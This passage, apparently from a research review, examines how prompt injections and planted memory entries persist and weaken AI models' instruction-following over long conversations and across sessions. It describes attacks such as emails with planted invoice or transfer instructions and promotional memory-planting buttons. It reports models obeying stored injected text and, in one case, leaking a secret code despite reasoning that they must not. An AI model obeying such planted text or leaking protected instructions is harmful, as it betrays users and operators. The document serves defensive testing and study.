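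These results don't separate obeyed injections from unobeyed ones, and the models tested are far smaller than those whose scores fell. Researchers could test whether attention explains those losses by taking an instruction-tuned model that rarely obeys injections and replacing the affected heads' outputs with those from a clean run, as Kukreja and colleagues did. They could then check whether the model completes more of the user's tasks.

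## Checking whether instructions weaken in long conversations

Models follow instructions less reliably in long conversations, even without injected text, for at least three reasons: the instruction gets further from the current reply, other instructions accumulate, and the model's own mistakes stay in the context, where later replies can repeat them. So if an assistant stops including the required reference number late in a long conversation, and the operator finds the planted invoice note further up, the note may not be the cause.

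Nearly all the evidence below comes from ordinary conversations, so it shows how far instructions can weaken without an attacker. Only one experiment used injected text, and that one did not compare short conversations with long ones.

### Repeating one question

In the basic test, the tester asks the same probe question at, say, turns 1, 10 and 50, and a program checks each answer for the reference number. The tester should ask each probe in a separate copy of the conversation, because otherwise the answer from turn 1 is still in the context at turn 10 and the model could follow its example.

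A language model is a poor substitute for the checking program. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment by Harada and colleagues in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model scored 65.7% of the replies as following all ten, but a program found that only 21.3% did.

A falling score shows that the instruction has weakened, but not why. The tester can separate the causes by writing the conversation history, instead of letting the model produce it, and changing one thing at a time.

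| Possible cause | What the tester varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0, 10 or 50 harmless turns between the instruction and the probe | The instructions, with every earlier reply following them |
| Competing instructions | 1, 10 or 50 instructions, with filler making up the length | The number of turns and the correct earlier replies |
| Earlier mistakes | None, half or all of the earlier replies lack the reference number | The number of turns and the instructions |

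Adding turns puts more distance between the instruction and the final reply, but it also lengthens the context. To separate these effects, the tester can keep all 50 turns and give the instruction at turn 1 in one version and at turn 49 in the other. If the model follows the late instruction but not the early one, total length can't be the whole explanation.

### Distance from the instruction

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, ran an early version of the probe test. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, then had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. One prompt might require every reply to be in French, while the other required a joyful tone. In that case, they went back to each round, replaced the message to the French-speaking copy with a probe question, and scored the answer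 with a language detector.

Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less over the eight rounds. It also gradually adopted the instruction in the other copy's prompt, presumably by picking up the style of that copy's messages, since it never saw the prompt itself. A planted note with an urgent or commercial tone might have a similar effect, but a note may appear only once, whereas the model read a new message from the other copy in every round.

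This design can't isolate the effect of distance, because by the eighth round the French-speaking copy's context also contained many messages in another style, and perhaps some English replies of its own. In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, attention to the system prompt stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If attention were simply spreading over more tokens, it would fall steadily. Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that the lost attention causes the drift, but note that they observed only that the two occur together.

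Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, varied the distance between an instruction and a message that contradicted it. They put the instruction in the system prompt, inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges, and ended with the contradicting user message. The model was supposed to follow the system prompt. At each distance, they tested 541 conflicts over rules such as required words or bullet counts, and 1,860 safety conflicts, in which the user tried to extract protected information or override a rule.

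Gemma-4-31B-IT, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 generally broke the system instruction more often at longer distances, especially when the conflict was over formatting or wording. Kariyappa and Suh then had a language model read the reasoning behind each failure. With no inserted exchanges, Qwen mostly recalled the instructions but prioritized the wrong one. As the distance grew, its reasoning more often omitted or misstated the relevant instruction.

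Sonnet 4.6 failed differently in the safety conflicts. Its reasoning usually reached the right decision, but its reply still broke the rule. In one such failure, a model's reasoning stated that the reply must not contain a secret code, but the reply rewrote the system prompt as pseudocode that included the secret code.

In a simpler test, the system prompt told Gemma to respond only in English, and the last user message asked it to rewrite its previous reply in French. Gemma kept to English in 61.7% of runs after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. It could still use the instruction, because it detected the conflict almost every time the researchers asked about it directly.

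Many operators would want an assistant to translate a reply on request, so this result may exaggerate how easily Gemma abandons more important rules. Gemma remained highly compliant in the safety conflicts at every distance. In a control where the last message was compatible with the system prompt, it passed 96.1% of the formatting and wording checks after eight exchanges, so distance can't have lowered its score there by more than 3.9 points. Distance seems to reduce compliance more when something else in the conversation conflicts with the instruction.

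A planted note could create a similar conflict, but these conflicts came from the user, whose latest message a model has good reason to take seriously. Kariyappa and Suh tested injected text only in a separate experiment on AgentDojo, where Sonnet 4.6 never carried out an injection and completed 86.5% of the user's tasks. There is no injection-free baseline to compare this with, so the result doesn't show how much, if at all, the injections it didn't follow reduced task completion.

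Gemma carried out 3.7% of the injections. When a second call to the model checked for conflicts and added a warning, that rate fell to zero, but task success rose only from 89.5% to 90.0%. Most of the failed tasks must therefore have had a cause other than the model carrying out injections, which could include injections it read and ignored.

Benchmarks with longer conversations also show instructions weakening. In *SEQUOR*, which Kutomanov reviews, models had to follow constraints taken from real conversations for 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several. A judge model scored the responses, and the figures don't separate the effect of distance from the instruction from the effect of the model's own earlier failures to follow it.

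Restating instructions can reverse much of the loss. In *MMMT-IF*, another benchmark in Kutomanov's review, users add formatting requirements over up to 20 turns. Three models followed 81% of the requirements at the first turn but only 64% at the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share followed by 22 points on average. The models could therefore follow many of the requirements they had dropped when these were listed together instead of scattered through the conversation.

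### The number of competing instructions

A dormant injection adds at least one instruction to the context. Whether that matters depends partly on how many instructions a model can handle. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this called IFScale. Models must write a business report containing up to 500 specified keywords, each of which counts as an instruction. With 500 keywords, the best of 20 models included only 68% of them.

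According to Kutomanov, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of keywords and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, and GPT-4o lost the most accuracy early on. Models also tended to favour instructions near the start of the list. This bias was strongest at 150 to 200 instructions and faded at the highest numbers, where errors occurred throughout the list.

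These limits are out of date. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI applications, reran the test in May 2026 for *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. It first tested three of the old models again and got similar results. Newer models included all 500 keywords, so Arize extended the list into the thousands. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop keywords at about 750 and missed nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, while GPT-5.5 included 99%, apart from one dip at 4,000.

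A single planted instruction is therefore unlikely to push a current model past its limit on this task. But the keywords never contradict each other, which makes the task easier. Arize acknowledges that including keywords is a proxy and doesn't prove that models can follow thousands of instructions of other kinds.

Stricter scoring makes the limits look much lower. In a 2026 experiment by Eliav, which Kutomanov also reviews, five models broke at least one rule in almost every reply once they had 80 rules to follow. A single violation fails the whole reply under this scoring, so the models may still have followed most of the rules. A tester who wants to know whether a planted note weakens a particular instruction should score that instruction separately.

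Adding instructions usually lengthens the prompt, so tests that vary the number of instructions also need to control for length. Wang and Sun did this in another experiment that Kutomanov describes. A model reads a series of changing values for several named items and has to report the latest value of each. With the input length fixed, Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to below 5% with 46. The items were facts, not instructions, but the result shows that competition between items can greatly reduce accuracy without any increase in length.

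Kutomanov's own experiment suggests that how often a model must apply each rule also matters. He gave GPT-4o mini rules for replacing one word with another in meaningless text. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when the text was as dense as possible with words to replace. A dormant note is an instruction the model should never apply, so it might take up less capacity than a rule in constant use, though the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

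### Tools and instruction files the task doesn't need

Developers often put a lot of unneeded text into the context. For example, an assistant may load the descriptions of fifty tools to book a train. Such text is a useful comparison for dormant injections because it is present on every call and nobody wrote it to cause harm.

In November 2025, Anthropic introduced a tool search feature that keeps most tool descriptions out of the context until the model searches for them. In internal tests with large collections of tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Without a filler control, the gain could come from either the shorter context or the removal of tools the model might choose by mistake.

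*AGENTIF* (2025) is a benchmark built from long system prompts for agents, which combine tool descriptions with many other rules. Its instructions average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Models generally did worse on instructions that were longer or had more constraints. However, the benchmark compares different instructions, so the longer ones may also describe harder tasks. It doesn't test whether removing an unneeded tool description would help.

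Many software projects contain a file called AGENTS.md, which gives coding agents standing instructions for working on the project. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without such files on software tasks. The files tended to lower the success rate, and they raised the cost by more than 20%.

The agents generally followed the files, for example by running more tests and looking through more of the project. The study therefore measures the drawbacks of obeying unnecessary instructions, not of reading and ignoring them. The closest parallel for injections is a model that partly obeys the injected text.

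### Mistakes that stay in view

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) compared giving a model a whole task at once with revealing it piece by piece. For example, a simulated user might first ask how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, then mention over several turns how many snowballs he wants, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. The researchers ran more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, maths and summaries.

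Average performance fell by 39% when the information arrived over several turns. Rewording can explain little of this drop, because models reached 95% of their score on the original wording when they received the same pieces as a list in one message. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop was still 33% in a follow-up by Laban's team on newer models.

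Laban and colleagues divided the loss into ability and reliability by running every task ten times. They measured ability, which they call aptitude, by the 90th percentile of the ten scores. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The researchers concluded that such conversations mostly make models less reliable rather than less able.

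This result comes partly from how aptitude and unreliability are defined. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, so each run scores 0 or 100. Suppose a model passes all ten runs of a task when it gets all the information at once, but only five when the information is spread out. Its average score halves, but its aptitude stays at 100 because the 90th percentile doesn't fall until fewer than two runs pass. Its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Separating aptitude from unreliability does show that models could often still solve the tasks, but it would classify many moderate losses of ability as unreliability.

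Outcomes vary more between runs late in a conversation. Even with the temperature set to zero, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still had an unreliability of at least about 30 points. Testing a planted note at turn 50 may therefore take more repeats than the same test at turn 1.

The researchers found that models often attempted a full answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and kept relying on that answer after the user supplied the missing facts. The researchers also tried restating the user's information. The table shows GPT-4o's average score on four of the tasks.

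| How GPT-4o received the task | Score |
|---|---|
| The original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| The pieces as a list in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then all the pieces together at the end | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contained everything the model needed, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received the pieces in a new conversation. The remaining loss must come from the earlier turns still in the context. Those turns include wrong answers but also add length, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the wrong answers.

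Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did isolate it. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers wrote the model's earlier replies themselves, so they could choose what share of them contained errors. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so a wrong total from an earlier turn didn't automatically make the next answer wrong.

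With an error-free history, any decline between turn 1 and turn 100 comes from the longer conversation. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with such a history. Adding errors to the history without changing the number of turns made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because a model trained to predict likely text continues a history full of errors with more errors.

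Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier history reduced the problem. The difficulty of each step may also matter. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested the same Qwen3 family on a counter that only had to go up by one each turn, and the models kept the count correctly.

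Reasoning did not protect every model in a later study. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) inserted wrong answers as if the assistant had given them, then had the user repeat the question. Five wrong answers lowered accuracy on programming problems by an average of 36% across GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last of which could use up to 2,048 tokens for reasoning. On spatial reasoning problems, earlier wrong answers lowered accuracy by 37%.

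This may be because the running total requires a new number each turn, so the model can't simply copy an earlier answer, whereas in the repeated questions it can copy the wrong answer. When seven smaller open models had seen the same wrong answer ten times on a four-option science test, 75% to 99% of their errors repeated it, compared with the 33% expected from choosing among the three wrong options at random.

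Nam and colleagues didn't compare the wrong answers with an equally long stretch of harmless conversation, but length alone wouldn't make a model choose that particular option. Users rarely repeat a question five times without comment, but the effect was present after one mistake and generally grew with each repetition.

Neither study involved an outsider's instructions, but both are relevant to planted notes because a note can cause a mistake once and then go dormant. If the assistant puts the attacker's address in one list of clients, it may copy the address from that list into the next one, even if it now ignores the note.

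### What companies have said about their assistants

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have all acknowledged problems with long conversations, but none of their statements below concerned injected text.

In February 2023, about a week after opening a preview of its Bing chatbot, Microsoft wrote that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or lead it to answer in a tone the company hadn't intended. Two days later it limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, saying that very long sessions could confuse the model. Microsoft published some usage figures, including that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, but not error rates by turn, so outsiders couldn't tell whether five turns was a sensible limit.

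In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates the safeguards. OpenAI didn't publish failure rates or specify how long a conversation had to be before this happened. Safety training isn't text in the context, so the content of the conversation, including the model's own earlier replies, is a more plausible explanation than distance from an instruction.

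Anthropic wrote in system prompts it published for its Claude apps in late 2025 that Claude may forget its instructions over long conversations, so the company can add a reminder to the end of a user's message. It didn't release measurements of how much Claude forgets or how much the reminders help.

Kariyappa and Suh provide some independent evidence on reminders. They added a general warning, after the conflicting message, to follow the higher-priority instruction. The warning sharply reduced failures in Gemma, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 in the conflicts over formatting and wording, but it could make Sonnet 4.6 fail more often in the safety conflicts. A reminder that helps with one kind of instruction therefore needs separate testing on others.

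Microsoft's limit could reduce all three causes, since a five-turn conversation puts little distance between the model and its instructions, and few instructions or mistakes can build up. A reminder brings the instructions closer but doesn't remove earlier mistakes. Outsiders can measure the problem with Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation*, the code released with the study by Laban and colleagues, although it uses simulated users.

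### Testing whether a planted note speeds up the decline

To find out whether a dormant note makes a long conversation worse, the tester can run the probe test with and without the note and compare the two declines. The figures below are invented.

| Replies with the reference number | Turn 1 | Turn 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 98% | 90% |
| With the note | 97% | 80% |
| Cost of the note | 1 point | 10 points |

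The conversation alone lowers the score by eight points. The note lowers it by one point at the start and ten by turn 50, so nine points of its effect appear only as the conversation continues. Someone who tested only at turn 1 would think the note was almost harmless. Comparing turn 50 with turn 1 in the poisoned conversation would lead them to blame the note for all 17 lost points.

The note might do this damage directly, or it might cause early mistakes that the model then repeats. To tell which, the tester can correct every earlier reply in both versions before asking the probe question at turn 50. If the drop caused by the note shrinks from ten points to three, about seven points came from the repeated mistakes. If it stays at ten, the note causes the drop directly.

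The note's position also needs to vary. A note the assistant read at turn 2 is almost as far from the probe as the system prompt is, whereas a note from turn 49 is much closer. The results on distance suggest that a late note might weaken the system prompt's effect more than an early one, especially if the note and the system prompt contradict each other. Filler and a harmless instruction should go in the same positions, for the same reasons as in a single-turn test.

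This comparison needs more data than a test at one turn because it measures the difference between two differences. If the results at the two turns are independent and equally variable, it takes about twice as many tasks to detect an effect of the same size. For example, if 10% of pairs disagree, it takes about 310 tasks to detect a five-point drop in performance from the note at one turn, and about 620 to detect that the drop has grown by five points between turns. The real number is probably higher than 620, since outcomes vary more in long conversations.

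## Following stored text across sessions

Starting a new session clears a long conversation and its mistakes, but notes in the memory store can reappear in later ones. To find out whether a planted note harms later answers, a tester has to trace it from the page where the assistant read it to the sessions where it comes up again.

Yang and colleagues used MemoryDojo to follow stored text across sessions. In their runs with a long benign history, task success was only slightly lower on average with planted text than without it, but some of the memory systems became worse at recalling that history.

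### From an email to a later answer

The assistant first reads the injected text, such as the email with the false invoice preference. In some assistants, the model then decides what to save and calls a memory tool. In others, a separate program reads the finished session and writes the notes.

A memory system can save injected text even when the model ignores it. In MemoryDojo, GPT-5.6 Luna obeyed the injection in 21 to 25% of the sessions where it first appeared, but four of the five memory systems saved at least part of it in 98 to 99% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this step may drop some of the information.

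The saved version can also change later. A-MEM keeps each session as a note, links related notes, and can revise older notes when new ones arrive. A planted instruction could therefore end up in a note about something else.

The software then selects what to load into the next session. Some assistants load certain memories every time, while others search the store for memories that match the user's request. Letta does both, loading its core memory blocks into every session and adding search results from past conversations and an archive after them. In one run, Letta had copied the planted instruction into a core block by the end of the first session, and that block was still at the top of the loaded memories before session 20.

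Planted text that a search doesn't return can still be loaded indirectly. In one Memora run, the search returned twelve facts, none containing the planted text. Memora also loaded seven past episodes linked to those facts, and one of them contained the planted text. A developer who checked only the search results would have concluded that the text had not been loaded.

Planted text can also spread to other memory entries. With A-MEM, in 40% of the sessions that loaded planted text, at least one loaded entry had acquired the text after the first session. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record it saves, so these copies must come from the assistant's own actions and replies or from the memory system's rewriting. An assistant that saves its entire context would probably make more copies.

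### How often the text was present but dormant

MemoryDojo contains 155 series of sessions, built from AgentDojo's 97 tasks. Each session is one task with a fresh context, but all the sessions in a series share a memory store. The planted text normally appears in the first session. Of the 155 series, 93 stay within one domain, such as banking, and 31 mix all four domains. The other 31 repeat the mixed series with a long history of harmless conversations already in the memory store.

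Yang and colleagues measure three rates:

insertion rate = runs with planted text in the store after the session where it appeared / all runs

retrieval rate = later sessions that loaded planted text / all later sessions

later obedience = later sessions in which the model pursued the attacker's goal / all later sessions

The planted text can affect later sessions only if it is retrieved from memory, so the retrieval rate minus the later obedience rate is the share of sessions in which the text was loaded but dormant. With A-MEM, that is 89.8 − 21.0, or about 69% of all later sessions. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna in the single-domain series, using planted text that the researchers had not optimised.

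| Memory system | Loaded (% of later sessions) | Obeyed (%) | Loaded but dormant (%) | Not loaded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8 | 21.0 | 69 | 10 |
| Memora | 86.2 | 20.4 | 66 | 14 |
| Letta | 64.9 | 15.3 | 50 | 35 |
| Mem0 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 49 | 43 |
| Graphiti | 33.4 | 7.8 | 26 | 67 |

Except with Graphiti, the most common outcome was that the text was loaded but dormant, rather than obeyed or absent. The attacker's goals included a $10 transfer and an email to a fixed address, which an assistant could carry out whatever the user had asked for. So much of the dormant text was probably text the assistant could have acted on but didn't, rather than text still waiting for a trigger, though this depends on how the researchers worded it.

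Firing was also concentrated in some runs. With Letta, the model obeyed the stored text in 15.3% of sessions after the first, but all of those sessions came from 16.7% of the runs. With A-MEM, the text fired after the first session in 46% of runs. Sessions in the same run share a store, so they aren't independent observations.

The dormant share also varies with the model. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta loaded the optimised text in every later session, and the model followed it in 15% of them, leaving it dormant in 85%. With GPT-5.4 mini, Letta loaded the text in 82% of later sessions, and the model followed it in 5% of all later sessions.

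### Later sessions and a longer history

In the mixed series, which run for up to 60 sessions, Yang and colleagues grouped the later sessions by their distance from the injection. With A-MEM, Graphiti, Mem0 and Memora, the model obeyed the injection less often after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten, and retrieval generally fell too. With Letta, obedience stayed at about 15% and retrieval above 50% at every distance, which is consistent with its use of blocks that are always loaded.

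The results for the longest distances come from few examples. Only six of the 31 mixed series have more than 30 later sessions, and the researchers ran each with four attacker goals. The decline could be partly due to the tasks in those six series.

Adding a benign history to the stores reduced retrieval much more clearly. Before the tasks began, the researchers filled each store with about 48 recorded conversations, or roughly 500 messages. The table compares the same mixed series when the store started empty and when it started with this history.

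| Memory system | Loaded, empty store (%) | Loaded, after history (%) | Dormant in context, empty store (%) | Dormant in context, after history (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0 | 38.0 | 62 | 33 |
| Memora | 74.4 | 44.2 | 66 | 39 |
| Letta | 55.7 | 7.9 | 41 | 8 |
| Mem0 | 38.0 | 19.4 | 32 | 17 |
| Graphiti | 13.2 | 5.3 | 10 | 4 |

For A-MEM and Memora, the history changed whether the planted text was loaded but hardly affected what the model did with it. The model obeyed loaded text about 12% of the time, with or without the history. The older memories mainly competed with the planted text for a place in the context.

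Letta changed the most. It loads its core memory blocks in every session, but planted text has to get into one of those blocks first. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influenced what Letta promoted to core memory and how it summarised new sessions. With those memories in place, Letta loaded planted text in 7.9% of later sessions, and the model never obeyed it.

Planting the text halfway through a single-domain series also lowered the retrieval rate, from 72% to 30% for Letta and from 93% to 79% for A-MEM. A test that starts with an empty store therefore tends to overstate how often planted text reaches a long-standing user's sessions.

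These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the first table, because the mixed series contain different tasks and appear to use the optimised text. On tasks in the text's target domain, the model obeyed 66% of the text that Letta loaded, which is close to the 64% for optimised text in the single-domain series and far from the 24% for the original version.

### The effect on tasks and on recall

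For the series with a long history, Yang and colleagues compared runs with and without planted text. They report that task success was "minimally impacted" but lower on average with the planted text. The model obeyed that text in at most 5.3% of later sessions, so the text was mostly dormant, and this comparison is the closest MemoryDojo comes to measuring the harm from dormant text.

The average loss could be small even if the loss was substantial in the sessions that loaded the text. Suppose dormant text lowered task success by eight points whenever it was in the context, about as much as Opus 4.7 lost on single AgentDojo tasks. With A-MEM, the text was dormant in the context in 33% of sessions after the history, so the average would fall by 2.7 points. With Letta, it would fall by 0.6. The result rules out a large average loss over many sessions but doesn't show that dormant text is harmless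 when present.

It would be more sensitive to compare only the sessions that loaded the text, each with the same session in a clean run. MemoryDojo already records what each session loaded.

At the end of each series, the researchers tested recall by asking a question about the benign history. In one history, the user had mentioned enjoying documentaries such as *Our Planet* and *Free Solo*. After 15 unrelated tasks, the researchers asked the assistant if it had any documentary recommendations for the evening. The answer should draw on the earlier conversation.

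With planted text, accuracy on these questions ranged from 64% for Mem0 to 77% for A-MEM. A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0 scored lower than in clean runs, while Letta and Memora showed no significant change. There were only 31 different questions, each asked after runs with four attacker goals, so one unusually fragile question could move a system's score by about three points.

Firing is unlikely to explain the whole loss of recall. In 69 to 87% of runs with the three affected systems, the text never fired after the first session, and the action it triggers, sending money, has little to do with remembering documentaries. In the remaining runs, an earlier firing could still have added misleading records to the store.

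The loss of recall also didn't follow how often the text reached the model. Graphiti loaded it in 5.3% of later sessions and lost recall, while Memora loaded it in 44.2% and showed no significant loss. If the recall questions retrieved the text about as often as the tasks did, interference inside the context can't explain much of Graphiti's loss. A better explanation would be that the text displaced useful memories or changed how Graphiti organised its facts. The comparison didn't test harmless extra text in the same email, which might have had the same effect.

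### Why the other task scores don't measure dormancy

In the single-domain series, task success with planted text ranged from 66% for Memora to 80% for Graphiti, which also loaded the text least often. More planted text in the context may not explain the lower success rates, because the memory systems also load different amounts of ordinary text and may affect task success even without an attack. The published scores for these series include no baseline without planted text to check this.

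The task success figures also combine sessions in which the model obeyed the injected text with sessions in which the text stayed dormant. With Letta, task success was 69% with the original text and 54% with the optimised text, but the share of later sessions in which the model obeyed the text rose from 15% to 46%. This increase in obedience could account for all the extra failures. With Memora, task success rose from 66% to 74%, even though obedience rose from 20% to 30%.

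Without a clean baseline, a tester can't calculate the minimum loss from unobeyed text, as was possible with the single-task results. Task success in MemoryDojo also includes the session where the text first appeared. These sessions make up 93 of the 802 in the single-domain series, so some of the loss may come from the email rather than from memory.

### Related and unrelated conversations

MemoryDojo shows what happens to planted text in a stream of tasks. *Hidden in Memory* separates later conversations by whether they relate to the false memory. It tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with false memories hidden in documents such as news articles, patents and code.

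Models that controlled their own memory tool saved 64 to 100% of the false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs, and 6.5 to 97% of those meant to change how an agent acts. Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rates in both groups. With a separate memory manager, the ranges were 14 to 86% and 5.5 to 82.5%.

The surrounding software explains part of this variation. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything under a GPT-style setup but less under setups modelled on Claude and Gemini, which presented documents and memory tools differently. The researchers also took 25 attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Both saved the false memory in 24 cases.

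For the later conversations, the study stored false memories alongside harmless ones, and a separate language model chose which to load. The study also measured how often an assistant used a false memory once it was in the context. The table gives the range across the six models.

| False memory about | Later conversation | Loaded (%) | Used once in context (%) | Unused once in context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
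| Preferences and beliefs | Related | 90–95 | 42–85 | 15–58 |
| Preferences and beliefs | Unrelated | 3–8 | 0–6 | 94–100 |
| Agent actions | Related | 94–98 | 60–89 | 11–40 |
| Agent actions | Unrelated | 13–18 | 6–17 | 83–94 |

With all stages combined, from storage to use, the false memories about preferences and beliefs succeeded in 41 to 74% of related conversations and at most 1% of unrelated ones. Those about agent actions succeeded in 3 to 66% of related conversations and at most 5% of unrelated ones. The low success rates in unrelated conversations are good for security, but they don't show whether the assistant's answers were worse, because the study scored only whether its behaviour reflected the false memory.

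The way an assistant loads its memories therefore determines how much dormant text enters its context. With the memory manager, an unrelated conversation loaded the false memory in at most 18% of cases. An assistant that loads every memory, as the study assumes ChatGPT does, would load the false one every time and leave it unused in at least 83% of cases. If dormant text harms ordinary answers, it would harm this kind of assistant most.

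### Attempts to plant recommendations

Companies have already tried to plant memories in real assistants. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law.

Most of the prompts were behind buttons offering to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant has less reason to distrust these prompts because they arrive as the user's own message rather than in a tool result. The most aggressive ones included whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to save.

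Microsoft counted attempts but didn't count how many succeeded or measure whether a saved recommendation changed any later answers. It says the attempts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour previously reported in its own Copilot. The post's examples of harm, such as a business losing its reserves on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

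A memory describing a company as trustworthy is harder to classify than a forwarding instruction. It has no clear trigger, and it could slightly change many answers, with the assistant citing the company sooner or describing it more warmly. A tester who checks only whether the assistant recommended the company could record the memory as dormant while it was shifting the assistant's judgement.

### When harmless memories change unrelated answers

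No study has measured such gradual shifts for dormant injections. The nearest evidence comes from studies of assistants that load harmless facts about the user when they aren't needed. A planted note disguised as a user preference would be much the same kind of input to the model.

The study with the best controls is *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave eight models professional tasks that required a tool call, along with memories of the user's private life. For example, a user who likes to skim novels asks the assistant to merge a large product catalogue, and the assistant chooses a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one.

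They ran each task with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories showing a trait such as impatience or thrift. The neutral memories matched the others in length, format and detail, much like filler in a test of planted text. The score is the share of important settings that became worse than they were without memories:

degradation rate = important settings that became worse / all important settings

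drift = degradation rate with trait memories − degradation rate with neutral memories

The degradation rate across the models ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 with the trait memories and from 0.05 to 0.12 with the neutral ones. The damage therefore came mostly from what the memories described rather than from the extra text in the context.

These are worst cases, because the researchers repeatedly revised each scenario to maximise drift in GPT-5.2. Some memories also shared words with the tool's settings. When the researchers removed this overlap by swapping in memories of the same trait from other scenarios, 85% of the drift remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4. Drift also persisted when three memory systems, including Mem0, handled storing and retrieving the preferences. These systems often dropped the personal context, so a habit of skimming novels could become a general preference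 for speed.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmless memories intrude on unrelated answers in ordinary conversation. It tested 18 models with sets of 4 to 16 memories. Failure rates ranged from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a Qwen3 reasoning model, with a median of 53%. Memories of a user's education, for instance, often intruded on answers about health.

The test's design raises these figures. The researchers selected examples that made other models fail, and they counted an example as a failure if any of three answers failed. A 53% failure rate could therefore mean that anywhere from 18% to 53% of individual answers failed. When the researchers randomly swapped the memories between examples, failure rates fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so an arbitrary memory evidently causes far fewer failures than one chosen to cause them.

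Memories of the user's beliefs had a stronger effect on judgement. With these memories in context, the median model deferred to the user instead of answering objectively in 97% of the examples. Such deference was much less common with memory switched off, but it still occurred. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes a related error, in which an assistant applies a memory about the user to other people or to a shared decision.

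*DRIFTLENS* (2026) compared models' stated reasoning with and without irrelevant facts about the user, and found medium to large shifts in all four models tested. In one case, the reasoning moved from protection and ethical responsibility towards emotional depth and authentic connection. The method doesn't check responses against correct answers, so it can't show whether these shifts made the advice worse.

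*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants with and without memory systems on 1,700 questions designed to reveal excessive personalisation. Overall scores were 26 to 61% lower with memory. On questions unrelated to the user's profile, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with a simple search system, and 38.0 to 48.2 with three systems that were more elaborate.

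The systems returned memories for these questions even when the match was poor, apparently because their designers worried more about missing a useful memory than about loading a useless one. Each memory token also received more than twice as much attention as a token of the user's question. With memory, an assistant's answers also became more similar to one another, which OP-Bench measures as part of its score. A user might notice a repetitive tone even if no single answer were wrong.

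### Memories that help by accident

Most of these tests looked for harm, so they could miss cases where an irrelevant memory improves an answer. In *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) counted both harms and improvements. They asked a model factual questions with and without one extra memory, a record of a web page visited in an earlier task. Four other memories stayed in the context both times.

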